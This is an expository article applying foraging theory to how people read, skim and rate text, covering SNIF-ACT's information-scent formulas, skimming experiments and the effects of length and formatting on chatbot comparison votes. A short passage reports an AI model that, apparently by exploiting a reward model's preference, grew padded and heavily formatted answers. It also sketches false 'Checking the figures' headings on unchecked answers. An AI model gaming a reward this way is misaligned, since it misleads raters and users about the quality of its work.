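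Players of the fishing game also tended to leave straight after a catch. A fifth of their departures came within four seconds of one, usually after a long wait. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect that players decided to go but held out for one more fish because they didn't want to waste the time they had already spent waiting. Payne and colleagues, who used a word puzzle, suggest instead that finishing a word creates a natural break, when switching is easiest. Either explanation could apply to a bored reader who finishes the paragraph before giving up on an article. In Wilke's word puzzle, though, departures straight after a success were rare, at 3.5 per cent, and Wilke and colleagues find the contrast with Payne's very similar task puzzling.

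The other patch seems to have had less influence than the theorem implies. Payne and colleagues paired a medium set of letters with an easier set for 20 students and with a harder set for another 20. Visits to the medium set averaged 113 seconds with the easier partner and 125 with the harder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later experiment with word-search puzzles, the screen showed how many words were left in each puzzle. Once students had seen both puzzles, they switched to the one with more words left 52 times and to the one with fewer 45 times. The groups were small and visits varied a lot in length, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Still, if raters behave the same way, whether they leave answer A will depend mainly on answer A.

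A log can look like a series of decisions to leave even if nobody made them. When people list members of a category from memory, they name related items in clusters, and one explanation is that they leave each cluster as it runs low. Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths, in *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, got similar patterns from a random walk through a network of word associations, with no rule for leaving. The same doubt applies to Duggan and Payne's proposal, in *Text Skimming* (2009), that readers skip ahead when the yield drops below a threshold.

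### Whether people notice the spread

Wilke and colleagues also varied the spread of finds by giving half of their participants only sequences of medium difficulty and the other half a mixture of easy and hard ones. As in the fishing game, this made almost no difference to when people left.

One likely reason is that the spread is hard to learn. A forager must visit many patches to judge how much they vary, and the typical fishing player visited only 14. A rater who has read 14 answers on different subjects probably knows no more about how errors are spread among them. Assuming that finds are clustered may also be safer. The best policy for clustered ponds achieves 85 per cent of the possible rate in even ponds, while the best policy for even ponds achieves only 41 per cent in clustered ones. But Wilke and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because their players could partly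 judge a sequence by its letters, which makes other rules better.

People do adapt in some visual tasks. In *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search*, groups of searchers looked at displays in which the number of targets followed different distributions with the same average, and their behaviour shifted as foraging theory predicts. In *Foraging with your eyes* (2025), participants collected fruit by looking at trees on a screen, and they searched differently when the fruit was all in one large patch than when it was scattered at random. That difference is easier to notice than the spread of fish among ponds, because a single find shows where to look next. Even bumblebees can do well at a related task, according to an update Hutchinson and colleagues later added to their paper's web page.

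### Staying too long

Of the 100 players in the fishing game, 96 stayed at ponds longer on average than was best. The table leaves out the first 15 minutes, when players were still getting used to the game.

| Ponds | Best average stay | Actual average stay | Share of the best rate achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 25 seconds apart | 100 seconds | 168 seconds | 84% |
| Random, 25 seconds apart | 103 seconds | 183 seconds | 86% |
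| Clustered, 25 seconds apart | 65 seconds | 207 seconds | 73% |
| Clustered, 15 seconds apart | 47 seconds | 170 seconds | 72% |

Players of the word puzzle also tended to stay too long. Wilke and colleagues calculated that they would have found words about 10 per cent faster if they had left each sequence after 70 per cent of the time they actually spent on it. Fifty of the 60 players would have gained from leaving earlier. In most animal studies, the animals also leave patches late.

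People sometimes judge well when to leave. In Wolfe's *When is it time to move to the next raspberry bush?* (2013), people picked berries on a screen and decided when to move to a new patch. Their behaviour closely matched the marginal value theorem when the patches were similar, but not when patch quality varied.

Constantino and Daw (2015), in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, studied how people learn the average rate that the theorem requires. Participants harvested apples from trees that yielded less each time, and walking to a fresh tree took time. One model keeps a running average of apples per second and leaves a tree when the next harvest looks worse than that average. It fitted the participants' choices better than a standard model of learning from reward. In such a model, each new result moves the average part of the way towards itself. If it moves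 a tenth of the way, an average of 1.0 apples per second drops to 0.95 after a spell at 0.5. Participants adjusted in the right direction when the orchard changed, but they too tended to overstay.

Players in the fishing game may have learned in the same way. They left a pond slightly sooner if the previous one had been good, but the effect was only just statistically significant.

Late leaving may come from short-sightedness. A player in the random ponds who cares only about the wait for the next fish will stay until the pond is down to about four fish, because moving means 25 seconds of travel and then a wait of more than 20 seconds. A player who maximises the long-run rate leaves when about six fish remain, because a new pond offers several quick catches after the first. Hutchinson and colleagues calculated that short-sighted players would stay for an average of 181 to 188 seconds where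 ponds were 25 seconds apart, and 133 seconds where they were 15 seconds apart. People stayed about as long as the first prediction but longer than the second. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* supports this kind of account because it links how rats forage to their preference for immediate over delayed rewards.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe their evidence for short-sightedness as only suggestive. In earlier experiments, people who had practised over many sessions came closer to maximising their long-run rate. Those tasks had predictable delays, which may have made it easier to work out what a fresh start was worth.

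The other view is that staying longer makes sense for someone who does not know the environment. The best stays in the table assume that the player already knows how the fish are spread, but no player knew this. Harhen and Bornstein (2023) argue for this view in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning*. In their model, a forager learns what kinds of patch the environment contains and gives less weight to future rewards when unsure about them. A known patch then looks better than an unknown one, so the forager stays longer. They report that people in a patch-leaving task adapted to how rich the environment was and how it changed, in ways that fit the model.

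Uncertainty about timing is also a reason to err on the late side. In the random ponds, leaving 45 seconds too early lowers the rate to about 7 per cent below the best, while leaving 45 seconds too late lowers it to about 3 per cent below. This can justify staying somewhat longer, but hardly three times as long, as players did in the clustered ponds.

One form of caution, the fear that the game would end while they were travelling, cannot explain why players stayed so long. When Hutchinson and colleagues added this risk to their model, it accounted for the long stays only if players expected a 50% chance of the game ending within 14 to 36 seconds, which is absurd in a 45-minute session.

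In both accounts, people give little weight to rewards from the next patch. The accounts differ on whether people do this out of habit or because they are unsure what that patch will yield. If uncertainty is the cause, people should leave sooner as they get to know an environment. Players of the fishing game did become more willing to leave. At the same stage of a visit and with the same gaps between catches, they were 1.6 times as likely to leave a pond reached after 45 minutes as one reached after 15. But they may have been learning about the ponds, or just discovering that leaving sooner worked better. Wolfe's good results with uniform patches also favour uncertainty as the explanation. The fishing game's ponds were alike too, which counts against it, although players may not have realised how alike they were.

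It would be rash to conclude that raters read too much of each answer. According to Zalabak and colleagues (2026, *Cognition*), most patch-leaving experiments use patches with shared statistical properties, so a single stable threshold works throughout. But a rater's queue may hold a recipe followed by a legal question, and a threshold learned on one could be wrong for the other. Raters may also break off partway through an answer. *Research on re-searching* (2024) examined this problem in visual foraging and concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "interrupted foraging is not disrupted foraging".

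Fishing players also had to judge each pond entirely by what they caught. In Wilke's puzzle, players could judge a sequence by its letters before finding any words, since sequences of common letters tend to contain more words. Players stayed longer with those sequences and relied on this cue more with experience. Given equal success so far, a player 20 minutes into the session was 1.07 times as likely to leave a sequence with rarer letters as one with more common letters. By 50 minutes, the ratio had risen to 2.6.

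## Information scent: judging text before reading it

Readers judge unread text by its headings, link text and opening sentences, much as Wilke's players judged a sequence by its letters. Pixelcharmer's *Cognitive Models for Web Design* quotes a 2001 definition of this *information scent* as an "(imperfect) perception of the value, cost, or access path of information sources".

Henley, who has studied how software developers look for information, uses two formulas to distinguish scent from value. If v is the value of a source and c is its cost, the best choice is the source with the highest v / c. Readers don't know either number in advance, so they estimate both and choose the source with the highest E(v) / E(c).

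These estimates are often wrong. *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* (Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues, 2016) reports that over half of developers' navigation choices gave them less value than they had predicted, and nearly 40 per cent took more effort than predicted. People would sometimes be disappointed even if their guesses were right on average, because they tend to choose the options they have overrated.

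Scent also differs from visual salience, which is how strongly something catches the eye. The word "Note" in bold type is salient but gives little idea of what follows. A sentence in regular type that begins "Before you touch the gas valve" is easy to overlook, but it has a strong scent for someone worried about safety.

### How SNIF-ACT scores a link

Fu and Pirolli (2007) describe SNIF-ACT, a program that simulates a person following links to find something on the web. It calculates a number for each link's scent using spreading activation, the idea that attending to one word makes related words more active in memory. The more a link's words activate the words of the user's goal, the stronger the link's scent.

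The activation of a goal word i is

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ,

where j runs over the words in the link. Bᵢ is the goal word's starting activation, which Fu and Pirolli set to zero because the goal stays the same throughout a task. Sⱼᵢ is the strength of association between link word j and goal word i, and Wⱼ is the attention the user gives to the link word. The scent of the link is the total over all the goal words:

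IS = Σᵢ Aᵢ.

The program estimates the associations from large collections of text. Sⱼᵢ is roughly the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance, so it is negative for words that occur together less often than chance would predict. An exact match with a goal word counts especially heavily.

The attention weight is 0.1e^(−0.2n). Fu and Pirolli describe n as the number of words in the link, but they also say that total attention levels off as a link gets longer, which is true only if n is the position of the word. With that reading, each word gets about 18 per cent less attention than the one before, and words after the twentieth hardly matter.

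Suppose someone with the goal "boiler cost" sees two links, "Installation prices" and "Heating history". The table gives invented figures for how many times more often than chance each pair of words occurs together.

| Link word | With "boiler" | With "cost" |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 20 | 5 |
| Prices | 8 | 20 |
| Heating | 50 | 2 |
| History | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first word of a link has a weight of 0.082 and the second 0.067. The scent of "Installation prices" is therefore

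0.082 × (ln 20 + ln 5) + 0.067 × (ln 8 + ln 20) ≈ 0.72.

The same sum for "Heating history" gives 0.28. "Heating" contributes as much as "Installation" does, but "History" has a negative association with both goal words.

In the first version of SNIF-ACT, the chance of choosing a link is proportional to e^(IS/τ), where IS is the link's information scent and τ sets the amount of randomness. With τ at 1, the value Fu and Pirolli used, the simulated user picks "Installation prices" 61 per cent of the time. For two links, this is the formula that reward models use for two answers, with scent in place of the score. Real scents are probably much larger than the ones in this example, as Fu and Pirolli put the likely range at 0 to 200. If one link's scent were 5 higher than the other's, the simulated user would pick it more than 99 per cent of the time.

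The calculation does not account for the linked page's accuracy. A page of made-up boiler prices would have the same scent as a page of real ones if the links to them used the same words.

### Reading on, clicking and going back

SNIF-ACT 1.0 assumed that people read every link on a page before choosing one. In version 2.0, the simulated user goes down the page one link at a time, and can read the next link, click the best one so far or go back to the previous page. Each option has a utility U, which the program updates after every link. If N is the number of links the user read before the current one, the updates are

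Reading on: U(new) = [U(old) + IS(this link)] / (1 + N)

Clicking: U(new) = [U(old) + IS(best link so far)] / (1 + 5 + N)

Going back: U(new) = mean scent of earlier pages − mean scent of links read on this page − 5.

The 5 in the formula for clicking makes an early click less likely, and the 5 in the formula for going back penalises going back. The program then chooses an option at random, using the same exponential formula as before to favour those with higher utility.

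Fu and Pirolli give an example in which earlier pages had a mean scent of 10. The first five links on the current page have scents of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and all the later ones have 2. With every utility starting at zero, the equations give these values:

| Link just read | Its scent | Reading on | Clicking | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.00 | 1.67 | −5.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.00 | 1.46 | −3.00 |
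| 5 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.13 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

At the fifth link, the simulated user has a 53 per cent chance of clicking the first link, which is still the best, and a 40 per cent chance of reading on. By the ninth link, going back is slightly more likely than either of those choices. The page's mean scent has dropped from 10 to 4.2, and is now below that of earlier pages by more than the penalty for going back. Reading on becomes less attractive partly because the links get worse and partly because the formula divides by a larger number at each link to account for reading time.

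This resembles Charnov's theorem, since the user leaves when the page compares badly with others. But SNIF-ACT uses expected value rather than actual gains, and it averages over everything read on the page so far, so a strong opening keeps the user there longer. If the first link had a scent of 2, the simulated user would go back immediately about 70 per cent of the time, however good the links further down were.

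### How well the model predicts people

Fu and Pirolli tested version 1.0 on four people who had to find a set of film posters and the date of a comedy troupe's visit. The participants thought aloud while software logged their actions and an eye tracker followed their gaze. Of their 91 clicks on links, 19 were on the link with the highest scent on the page and 15 on the link with the second highest. Only five were on the first or second link from the top. Mean scent fell just before people left a site, as the theory predicts, but there were so few departures that the drop could easily be due to chance.

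The test of version 2.0 used data from 74 people who looked for information on Yahoo's help site or on the intranet of Pirolli and Card's research centre. The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in how often people chose each link on the Yahoo site and 69 per cent on the intranet. Version 1.0 accounted for 62 and 35 per cent. A rival model, in which the chance of clicking depended only on how far down the page the simulated user had got, explained 45 and 3 per cent.

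Version 2.0 also accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in how often people went back from each Yahoo page, and 73 per cent for the intranet pages. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. People went back only 141 times, and Fu and Pirolli left out the least visited 30 per cent of pages and returned the simulated user to the human's path after each wrong choice. Nobody changed the scent of a page while keeping everything else the same, so the test can't show that falling scent made people leave.

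When Fu and Pirolli let the program navigate on its own, version 2.0 never found the right page on four of the intranet tasks, and neither did any participant. Version 1.0 found those pages in 7 to 24 per cent of runs, presumably because it read every link. People seem to settle for a good enough link near the top, so they can miss a better one lower down even when its scent is strong.

### Scent inside a long answer

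Headings, bold phrases and bullet points in a long answer from an AI model work much like link text, because a reader can use them to choose what to read before reading a full sentence. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) found that the average ChatGPT response in real conversations had between two and three headings, nearly seven bullet points, two numbered points and almost eleven bold phrases.

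Readers also use these cues to decide what to skip. If a section called "Costs" comes before one called "Cost summary", the reader can guess that the second will repeat the first. If a paragraph opens by restating the question, the reader can guess that the rest will be repetition too. Readers can test a guess quickly by reading a line of the text below the heading, without waiting for a page to load.

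Scent helps only when the reader has a goal that the cues can match. Someone who wants to know what a boiler costs will find the right heading quickly. A rater checking an answer for mistakes can't search this way, because headings name topics and don't mark errors. If dangerous advice about a gas valve comes under "Final tips", the heading gives the rater no reason to read it.

Cues matter even more to people who can't glance at a page. The 14 blind people interviewed for *Finding the Signal in the Noise* used screen readers, which read text aloud in order but can jump between headings, links and lists. All of them wanted headings in the forums where they looked for technical help. One said of AI-written answers that "a giant block of text is almost impossible to skim".

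Scent in the forums was weak. Links had labels such as "here", and different people called the same thing "setup", "install" or "config". Important warnings sometimes appeared unmarked in the middle of a reply. AI tools had a stronger scent at first because they gave a direct answer, but participants then had to check the answer for menus and buttons that didn't exist. They often moved between the two, leaving forums when navigation became too much work and AI tools when checking did. Foraging theory predicts this switching, but the study relied on interviews and did not measure what people gained or how long they took.

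### False scent

A cue has false scent when it leads readers to expect something the text does not provide. In *Conversations over Clicks* (2025), a researcher using a chatbot to learn followed up a promising detail and could not verify it from any outside source. Some of the blind participants also encountered invented references with plausible titles, version numbers and web addresses, and had to open the links and check other sources to tell that they were fictitious.

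These people discovered the problem because they followed the cue. False scent is harder to discover when it leads someone to skip the text. Suppose an answer opens with the confident claim that a new boiler will pay for itself in six years. The argument below gives a price of £3,000 and savings of £300 a year, so the payback would take ten years. Further down, a section headed "Checking the figures" only repeats the six-year claim.

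A student who wants to learn the calculation has a reason to read that section, but a rater who wants confidence in a verdict has less reason, because the heading suggests that someone has already checked the figures. A rater who skips the section becomes more confident because of a check that never happened, and may never find out that it didn't.

How far a rater can trust the heading depends on how often a real check follows it. Suppose that half of all answers contain a real check. If 90 per cent of those answers have the heading and only 10 per cent of the others do, seeing it raises the chance of a real check from 50 per cent to 90 per cent. If 80 per cent of the others also have it, the chance rises only to 53 per cent. The heading looks the same in both cases, so a rater has to read some of these sections in full to find out which case applies.

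In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how people miss errors in answers that look sound. Three academics assessed answers from four chatbots over three rounds, the last of which included questions about things that did not exist. When asked about changes in a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported this. Another chatbot, LeChat, suggested three cherry-blossom festivals for a mid-May trip to Japan and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms would usually be over by then. Evaluators rarely reported misplaced information like this.

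The evaluators tended to treat length, density and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were poor. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators relied heavily on skimming and matching keywords. The name of a country or institution could make an answer seem relevant even when the connections between its facts were wrong. SNIF-ACT would produce the same error, because its scent scores depend only on associations between words.

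This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a very small group. The evaluators belonged to the research team, and the assessment forms changed between rounds. Oliveira and colleagues also inferred the skimming from scores and comments. They did not record what anyone read, so an evaluator could have read every word about the UNESCO charter and still not noticed that the list made no sense.

### Length and formatting in public comparisons

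Much larger numbers of people vote on public comparison sites, which show two answers from unnamed models and ask which is better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the effect of style by adding a term to the usual ranking formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γd)).

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference between their answers in some feature such as length, and γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. Length mattered most, and headings, bold type and lists mattered much less. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

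On another site, an answer won 20 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival, and 67 per cent when it was 2,000 longer, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). People also tended to prefer answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that unmeasured factors could explain all these patterns.

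Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site, using only the text visible when each person voted. They measured each feature in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers typically differ. One standard deviation more bold type went with 19 per cent higher odds of winning after they adjusted for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. The figure fell to 11 per cent when they also adjusted for length and language, because long answers tend to have more bold. An 11 per cent increase in the odds would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 per cent to about 53.

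Length itself was associated with 8 per cent higher odds, and lists had no clear association of their own. Varied vocabulary had the strongest positive association, at 17 per cent. Extra length made much more difference among short answers than among long ones, as one would expect if short answers often leave out something useful.

### Why formatting wins

Formatting could win votes because it guides readers to the parts they need, because voters judge the formatting instead of reading, or because it makes the text easier to understand. It could also be more common in answers with better content. Formatted answers would win more often in all of these cases, so counting votes can't tell us which explanation is right.

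In the French data, bold type went with 16 per cent higher odds of winning a vote when the user had sent only one message, but only 3 per cent higher odds in longer conversations. The figure for varied vocabulary barely changed. Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that voters use bold as a sign of quality when they have little else to judge by. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who continue may have different questions or aims from those who stop.

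People can see bold type at a glance, but they have to read to notice varied wording. The strong association between varied wording and winning therefore suggests that many voters read at least part of the answers, unless varied wording just goes with more specific content. The preference for slow loading, if real, is hard to explain as help with reading, because a delay neither guides the reader nor makes a sentence clearer.

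Adjusted rankings also do not show whether the influence of formatting is only a bias. If it were, removing it should bring the rankings closer to independent tests of what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such tests, and the adjustment slightly lowered the agreement with every one, though the differences could be due to chance. Also, the tests measure a model's ability, and a capable model can still write an answer that is hard to use.

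Zilinskas and colleagues argue that separating bias from quality requires an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed. To find out why formatting works, the experimenters would also need to record what people read, plant errors, and make some headings misleading. If formatting mainly replaces reading, answers with misleading headings should win about as often as those with accurate ones. If it guides reading, accurate headings should change which passages people read and which errors they find. If it aids understanding, people who read the formatted version should do better on questions about the content.

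Training can magnify any preference in the votes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an AI model trained with a reward model that had learned from English-language preference judgments. The AI model's answers became much longer, well beyond anything in the reward model's training data, and gained more headings, bold phrases and list items. The researchers suspect that the AI model was exploiting a preference for long answers in the judgments. If a heading such as "Checking the figures" wins votes whether or not a check follows, the same process would put it on more unchecked answers, and raters could rely on it less and less as a sign that the figures had been checked.

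## How readers skim documents and leave web pages

Information scent helps people choose where to start. Once they are reading, they can also use what they have learned so far to decide whether to continue. In 2007, the psychologists Reader and Payne suggested that people who are short of time might read until the rate at which they are gaining information drops below a threshold, then jump to the start of the next patch.

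Reader and Payne use the term "satisficing" for leaving a text once it is no longer good enough, without comparing it with the others. The alternative they considered was sampling, in which people look briefly at every text and compare them before choosing what to study.

In Reader and Payne's first experiment, people had 7 or 15 minutes to learn about the human heart from four online texts of about 1,500 words each, and then wrote a short essay. The easiest text came from a children's book and the hardest from a medical school book, but nothing on the screen showed this. People who already knew more about the heart spent more of their time on the harder texts, and satisficing was much more common than sampling. When a second experiment provided an outline of each text, sampling became the most common strategy, presumably because the outlines made the texts easier to judge in advance, but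 this made no difference to how much people learned.

The threshold account leaves open how readers measure their rate of gain, which affects when they leave. Suppose a reader wants at least one useful fact every ten seconds, and a paragraph yields one every five seconds for half a minute and then nothing. If the reader averages over the whole visit, the rate falls below the threshold after 60 seconds. If only the last 20 seconds count, it falls below after 45 seconds. Duggan and Payne, who tested the account on single documents, accept that nobody knows how readers measure their gains, though they mention Green's rule as a possible mechanism.

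The size of the patch is also uncertain. In Reader and Payne's experiment, on most visits to a text, people went through all four pages in order. So when they gave up on a page, they usually went on to the next page of the same text, which suggests that the patch was a page or smaller. Duggan and Payne thought it was probably a paragraph, because a paragraph usually has one topic and its beginning is easy to spot.

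### Skimming compared with reading half the text

Earlier experiments had found little evidence that skimming works. In a 1982 study by the psychologist Michael Masson, faster reading reduced people's memory for important and unimportant statements by about the same amount. Duggan and Payne suspected that the texts in such studies, mostly between 100 and 1,000 words, were too short to give readers much to choose from. They also pointed out that people remembered important statements better to begin with, which makes it hard to compare the two declines.

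Duggan and Payne kept the reading time fixed and varied how freely people could read. They gave 32 students two articles from *Scientific American*, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Each article had a little over 3,000 words, which they arranged into 11 pages with headings. The students had just over five minutes for each article. They could skim one freely, but could open only the first or second half of the other, and had to read that half straight through at their normal speed.

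Students would have had to read 600 words a minute to finish a whole article in that time. At the normal speed of about 225, they would have read about 1,200 words, so most could not have finished even half an article.

The students then judged whether each of 54 statements was true, according to the whole article. A third of the statements were important points, a third were minor details, and a third were inferences from the text. Duggan and Payne measured how well people told true statements from false ones with a standard score:

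d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of true statements that a person calls true, and F is the share of false statements they call true. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who guesses scores zero on average. Skimmers accepted 83 per cent of the true important statements and 28 per cent of the false ones, which gives z(0.83) − z(0.28) = 0.95 + 0.58, or about 1.5. Their individual scores averaged slightly higher, at 1.67.

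The table gives the average scores from this experiment and the three that followed, each with 32 new students.

| Experiment | What the comparison readers could see | Important points: skimming / comparison | Minor details: skimming / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First or second half of the article | 1.67 / 1.13 | 0.92 / 0.86 |
| 2 | First half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.27 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
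| 2 | Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.21 | 0.85 / 0.61 |
| 3A | Half the topics on a site with few links | 1.19 / 1.22 | 0.67 / 0.76 |
| 3B | Half the topics on a site with more links | 1.44 / 1.05 | 0.65 / 0.89 |

In Experiment 1, skimming clearly helped with important points but made no reliable difference for minor details or inferences. Skimmers were also no better at remembering which page a sentence came from.

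### Where skimmers looked

In Experiment 2, Duggan and Payne tracked the students' eye movements. The comparison readers saw either the first or the second half of every paragraph, with rows of Xs in place of the rest. Each half averaged about 54 words.

Skimmers spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second. The threshold account predicts this if each paragraph is a patch, because readers start every paragraph but abandon many partway through. Skimmers also spent more time on early pages and on paragraphs near the top of a page, and raters show a similar bias toward openings.

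Duggan and Payne suggest that later pages yield less because they repeat earlier material and because writers put important points first. Readers might also judge the paragraph, the page and the document together, and become harder to please after a dull stretch. But skimmers opened about nine of the 11 pages on average, nearly always in order, so many probably ran out of time before the end. This may be a simpler explanation for the bias toward early pages. In Experiment 1, people reading half an article straight through also spent longer on its first page than on its last.

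In the eye-tracking data, skimmers also tended to glance across a whole page before starting to read, which the threshold account doesn't cover. Their first look at the opening half of a paragraph lasted about a fifth of a second on average, far too short to read 50 words. They may have been checking the layout or looking for familiar terms, which would be a quick form of sampling.

### Choosing what matters or spreading attention

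The memory results from Experiment 2 cast doubt on the idea that skimmers pick out what matters. Skimmers scored slightly higher than people who saw half of every paragraph, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps skimmers did better in Experiment 1 only because they covered the whole article, while the comparison readers missed half of it.

Duggan and Payne accept that this may be the main reason, but argue that spreading attention is a good strategy in its own right if sections of a text have diminishing returns.

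The experiment provides good support for leaving early, but weaker support for the threshold account. A reader could get the same benefit from a fixed habit, such as reading half of every paragraph, without monitoring anything. It does not show that the students' own judgments about when to leave added much.

However, the design put skimmers at a disadvantage. Duggan and Payne divided each paragraph so that each half contained equal numbers of important and unimportant test statements, so students who favoured openings could not benefit from writers' usual habit of putting important points first. With only 32 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest advantage.

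Duggan and Payne (2011), in *Skim reading by satisficing*, returned to the same eye-movement data and concluded that skimmers focused on the most important information and that this improved their memory of the text. This finding addresses the objection more directly than a bias toward openings does. But it comes from the same students and articles, and any selection the skimmers made did not give them a clear lead over the half-paragraph readers.

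Spending more time on an important idea may not help people remember it. In an eye-tracking study led by Yeari, the time people spent on central information did not predict how well they remembered it, but the time they spent on peripheral information did.

### What a click costs

Experiments 3A and 3B turned the articles into small websites. The home page linked to four topics, each with a main page and one or more pages below it. In 3A, readers could only move up and down this structure, so they had to go back through the home page to change topics. In 3B, all the pages within a topic linked to one another and to the start of the next topic. Readers in the comparison group could open only two of the four topics.

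Skimming again helped people remember important points in Experiment 3B, but not in 3A. Skimmers opened about nine pages in both experiments. They returned to pages an average of about seven times in 3A, five times in 3B and once in Experiment 1. Duggan and Payne conclude that skimming works only when readers can move around easily. This is plausible, but different students took part in 3A and 3B, and Duggan and Payne did not directly test the difference between the two experiments.

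In a 2001 experiment, Duggan and Payne had people follow instructions on a screen. People who had to click a button to see the instructions read more of them at a time than people who could always see them, as the marginal value theorem predicts.

Reading in larger chunks also helped people better understand what the instructions described. Making it take slightly more effort to move between parts of a document can therefore help readers who need to understand each part well, but hinder those who want an overview.

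### Calling more statements true

In Experiment 1, skimming also made people more willing to call a statement true, whether or not it was. Skimmers accepted 70 per cent of the true minor details and 40 per cent of the false ones, compared with 61 per cent and 32 per cent for people who read half the article. Skimmers were no better at telling true details from false ones.

A similar shift appeared in Experiment 3A, but only among students who skimmed the second of their two articles. Experiments 2 and 3B showed no reliable difference. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may think they have understood more than they have.

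People who had seen only half an article may also have been more cautious because they knew they had missed a lot. This would explain why the shift did not appear in Experiment 2, where the comparison readers had seen part of every paragraph. But the shift should then have appeared in Experiment 3B, where the comparison readers had missed half of the topics. The results are too inconsistent to favour either explanation.

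The false statements were also not in the articles. Duggan and Payne made them by changing the meaning of true ones. A reader who accepted one had failed to remember what the article said, which is different from believing an error in the text. The experiments do not show whether skimming makes readers more likely to believe errors they read.

### Adjusting to the time and the task

If people do monitor what they gain, the texts they stay with should depend on how much time they have and what they need to learn. Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012) tested this in *Adaptive browsing*, using the texts about the heart. They reasoned that a hard text offers more but is riskier, because the reader may run out of time before understanding it. People should therefore prefer easier texts when time is short and harder texts when they expect difficult questions.

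In the first experiment, students studied either four or eight texts for a test. Some had 15 minutes, while others had to study for at least 30 minutes and could take up to 45. In the second, students had four texts and expected either easy or difficult questions. The table shows the average share of time students spent on the easiest and hardest texts when they had four.

| Students' situation | Easiest text | Hardest text |
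|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40% | 11% |
| At least 30 minutes | 26% | 17% |
| Expecting easy questions | 43% | 9% |
| Expecting difficult questions | 21% | 19% |

Both predictions held. The effect of time pressure also appeared with eight texts. But in Reader and Payne's experiment, people with 15 minutes had favoured the easiest text more than those with seven did. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that seven minutes was too short for preferences to show.

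Wilkinson and colleagues used the order and length of students' visits to the texts to find out how they divided their time. They counted students as satisficing if their first visit to each text was their longest, and as sampling if they looked at all the texts, or any four of the eight, in the first third of the time. In the first experiment, 46 of the 60 students satisficed and four sampled. Sampling was more common in the second experiment, especially among students who expected difficult questions, but the difference between the groups of students could be due to chance.

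This definition of satisficing is broad enough to include a student who read each text once, for the same number of minutes, without monitoring anything. Equal visits can't fully explain the results, however, because they would not produce a preference for easy texts. Among satisficers with four texts, first visits to the easiest text took up 40 per cent of the time under more pressure and 23 per cent under less. These students must have been responding to something in the texts, but it could have been boredom or confusion rather than a falling rate of gain.

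It is also unclear whether these adjustments helped. In the first experiment, students given at least 30 minutes learned no more than those given 15. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest their test may have been a poor measure of learning, and argue that the result has no bearing on whether people divided their time sensibly. That is fair, but the experiment still found no measured benefit from this sensible change in behaviour.

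### A model that measures comprehension

None of these studies measured what readers gained from moment to moment. A computer model of reading might provide such a measure, because it has to represent comprehension as a number. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is "resource-rational", meaning that it makes the best use of limited time, attention and memory. It simulates a reader who decides which letters to look at, which words to skip and which sentences to reread. For each decision, the simulated reader weighs the expected improvement in comprehension against the time and effort required.

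The model gives each sentence a score φ between 0 and 1 for how well it fits with the rest of the text, using a language model to estimate coherence. Comprehension of the text so far is the geometric mean of the scores for the n sentences already read:

U = (φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φₙ)^(1/n).

A geometric mean gives extra weight to low scores. If four sentences score 0.8 and a fifth scores 0.2, their geometric mean, U, is 0.61. Rereading the weak sentence until it scores 0.8 would raise U to 0.80, while improving one of the others to 0.9 would raise it only to 0.62. The simulated reader therefore goes back to sentences it has understood poorly.

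Bai and colleagues compared the model with 32 people who read short texts in 30, 60 or 90 seconds. With 30 seconds, people skipped 39 per cent of words and answered 59 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly. With 90 seconds, they skipped 31 per cent, went back to earlier words much more often, and got 83 per cent right. The model's behaviour changed in similar ways. It was not trained on human eye movements, but Bai and colleagues had adjusted several of its settings to match human results, including results under time pressure, which partly explains the similarity.

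The model's measure of comprehension, U, is an average, whereas the threshold account needs gain to be a running total, as it is in foraging theory. Reading another sentence that is as clear as the earlier ones therefore leaves U unchanged. On U alone, a reader who understood one sentence perfectly and then stopped would get the highest possible score. The model avoids this by heavily penalising stopping before the end, and under time pressure it adds a bonus for progress through the text.

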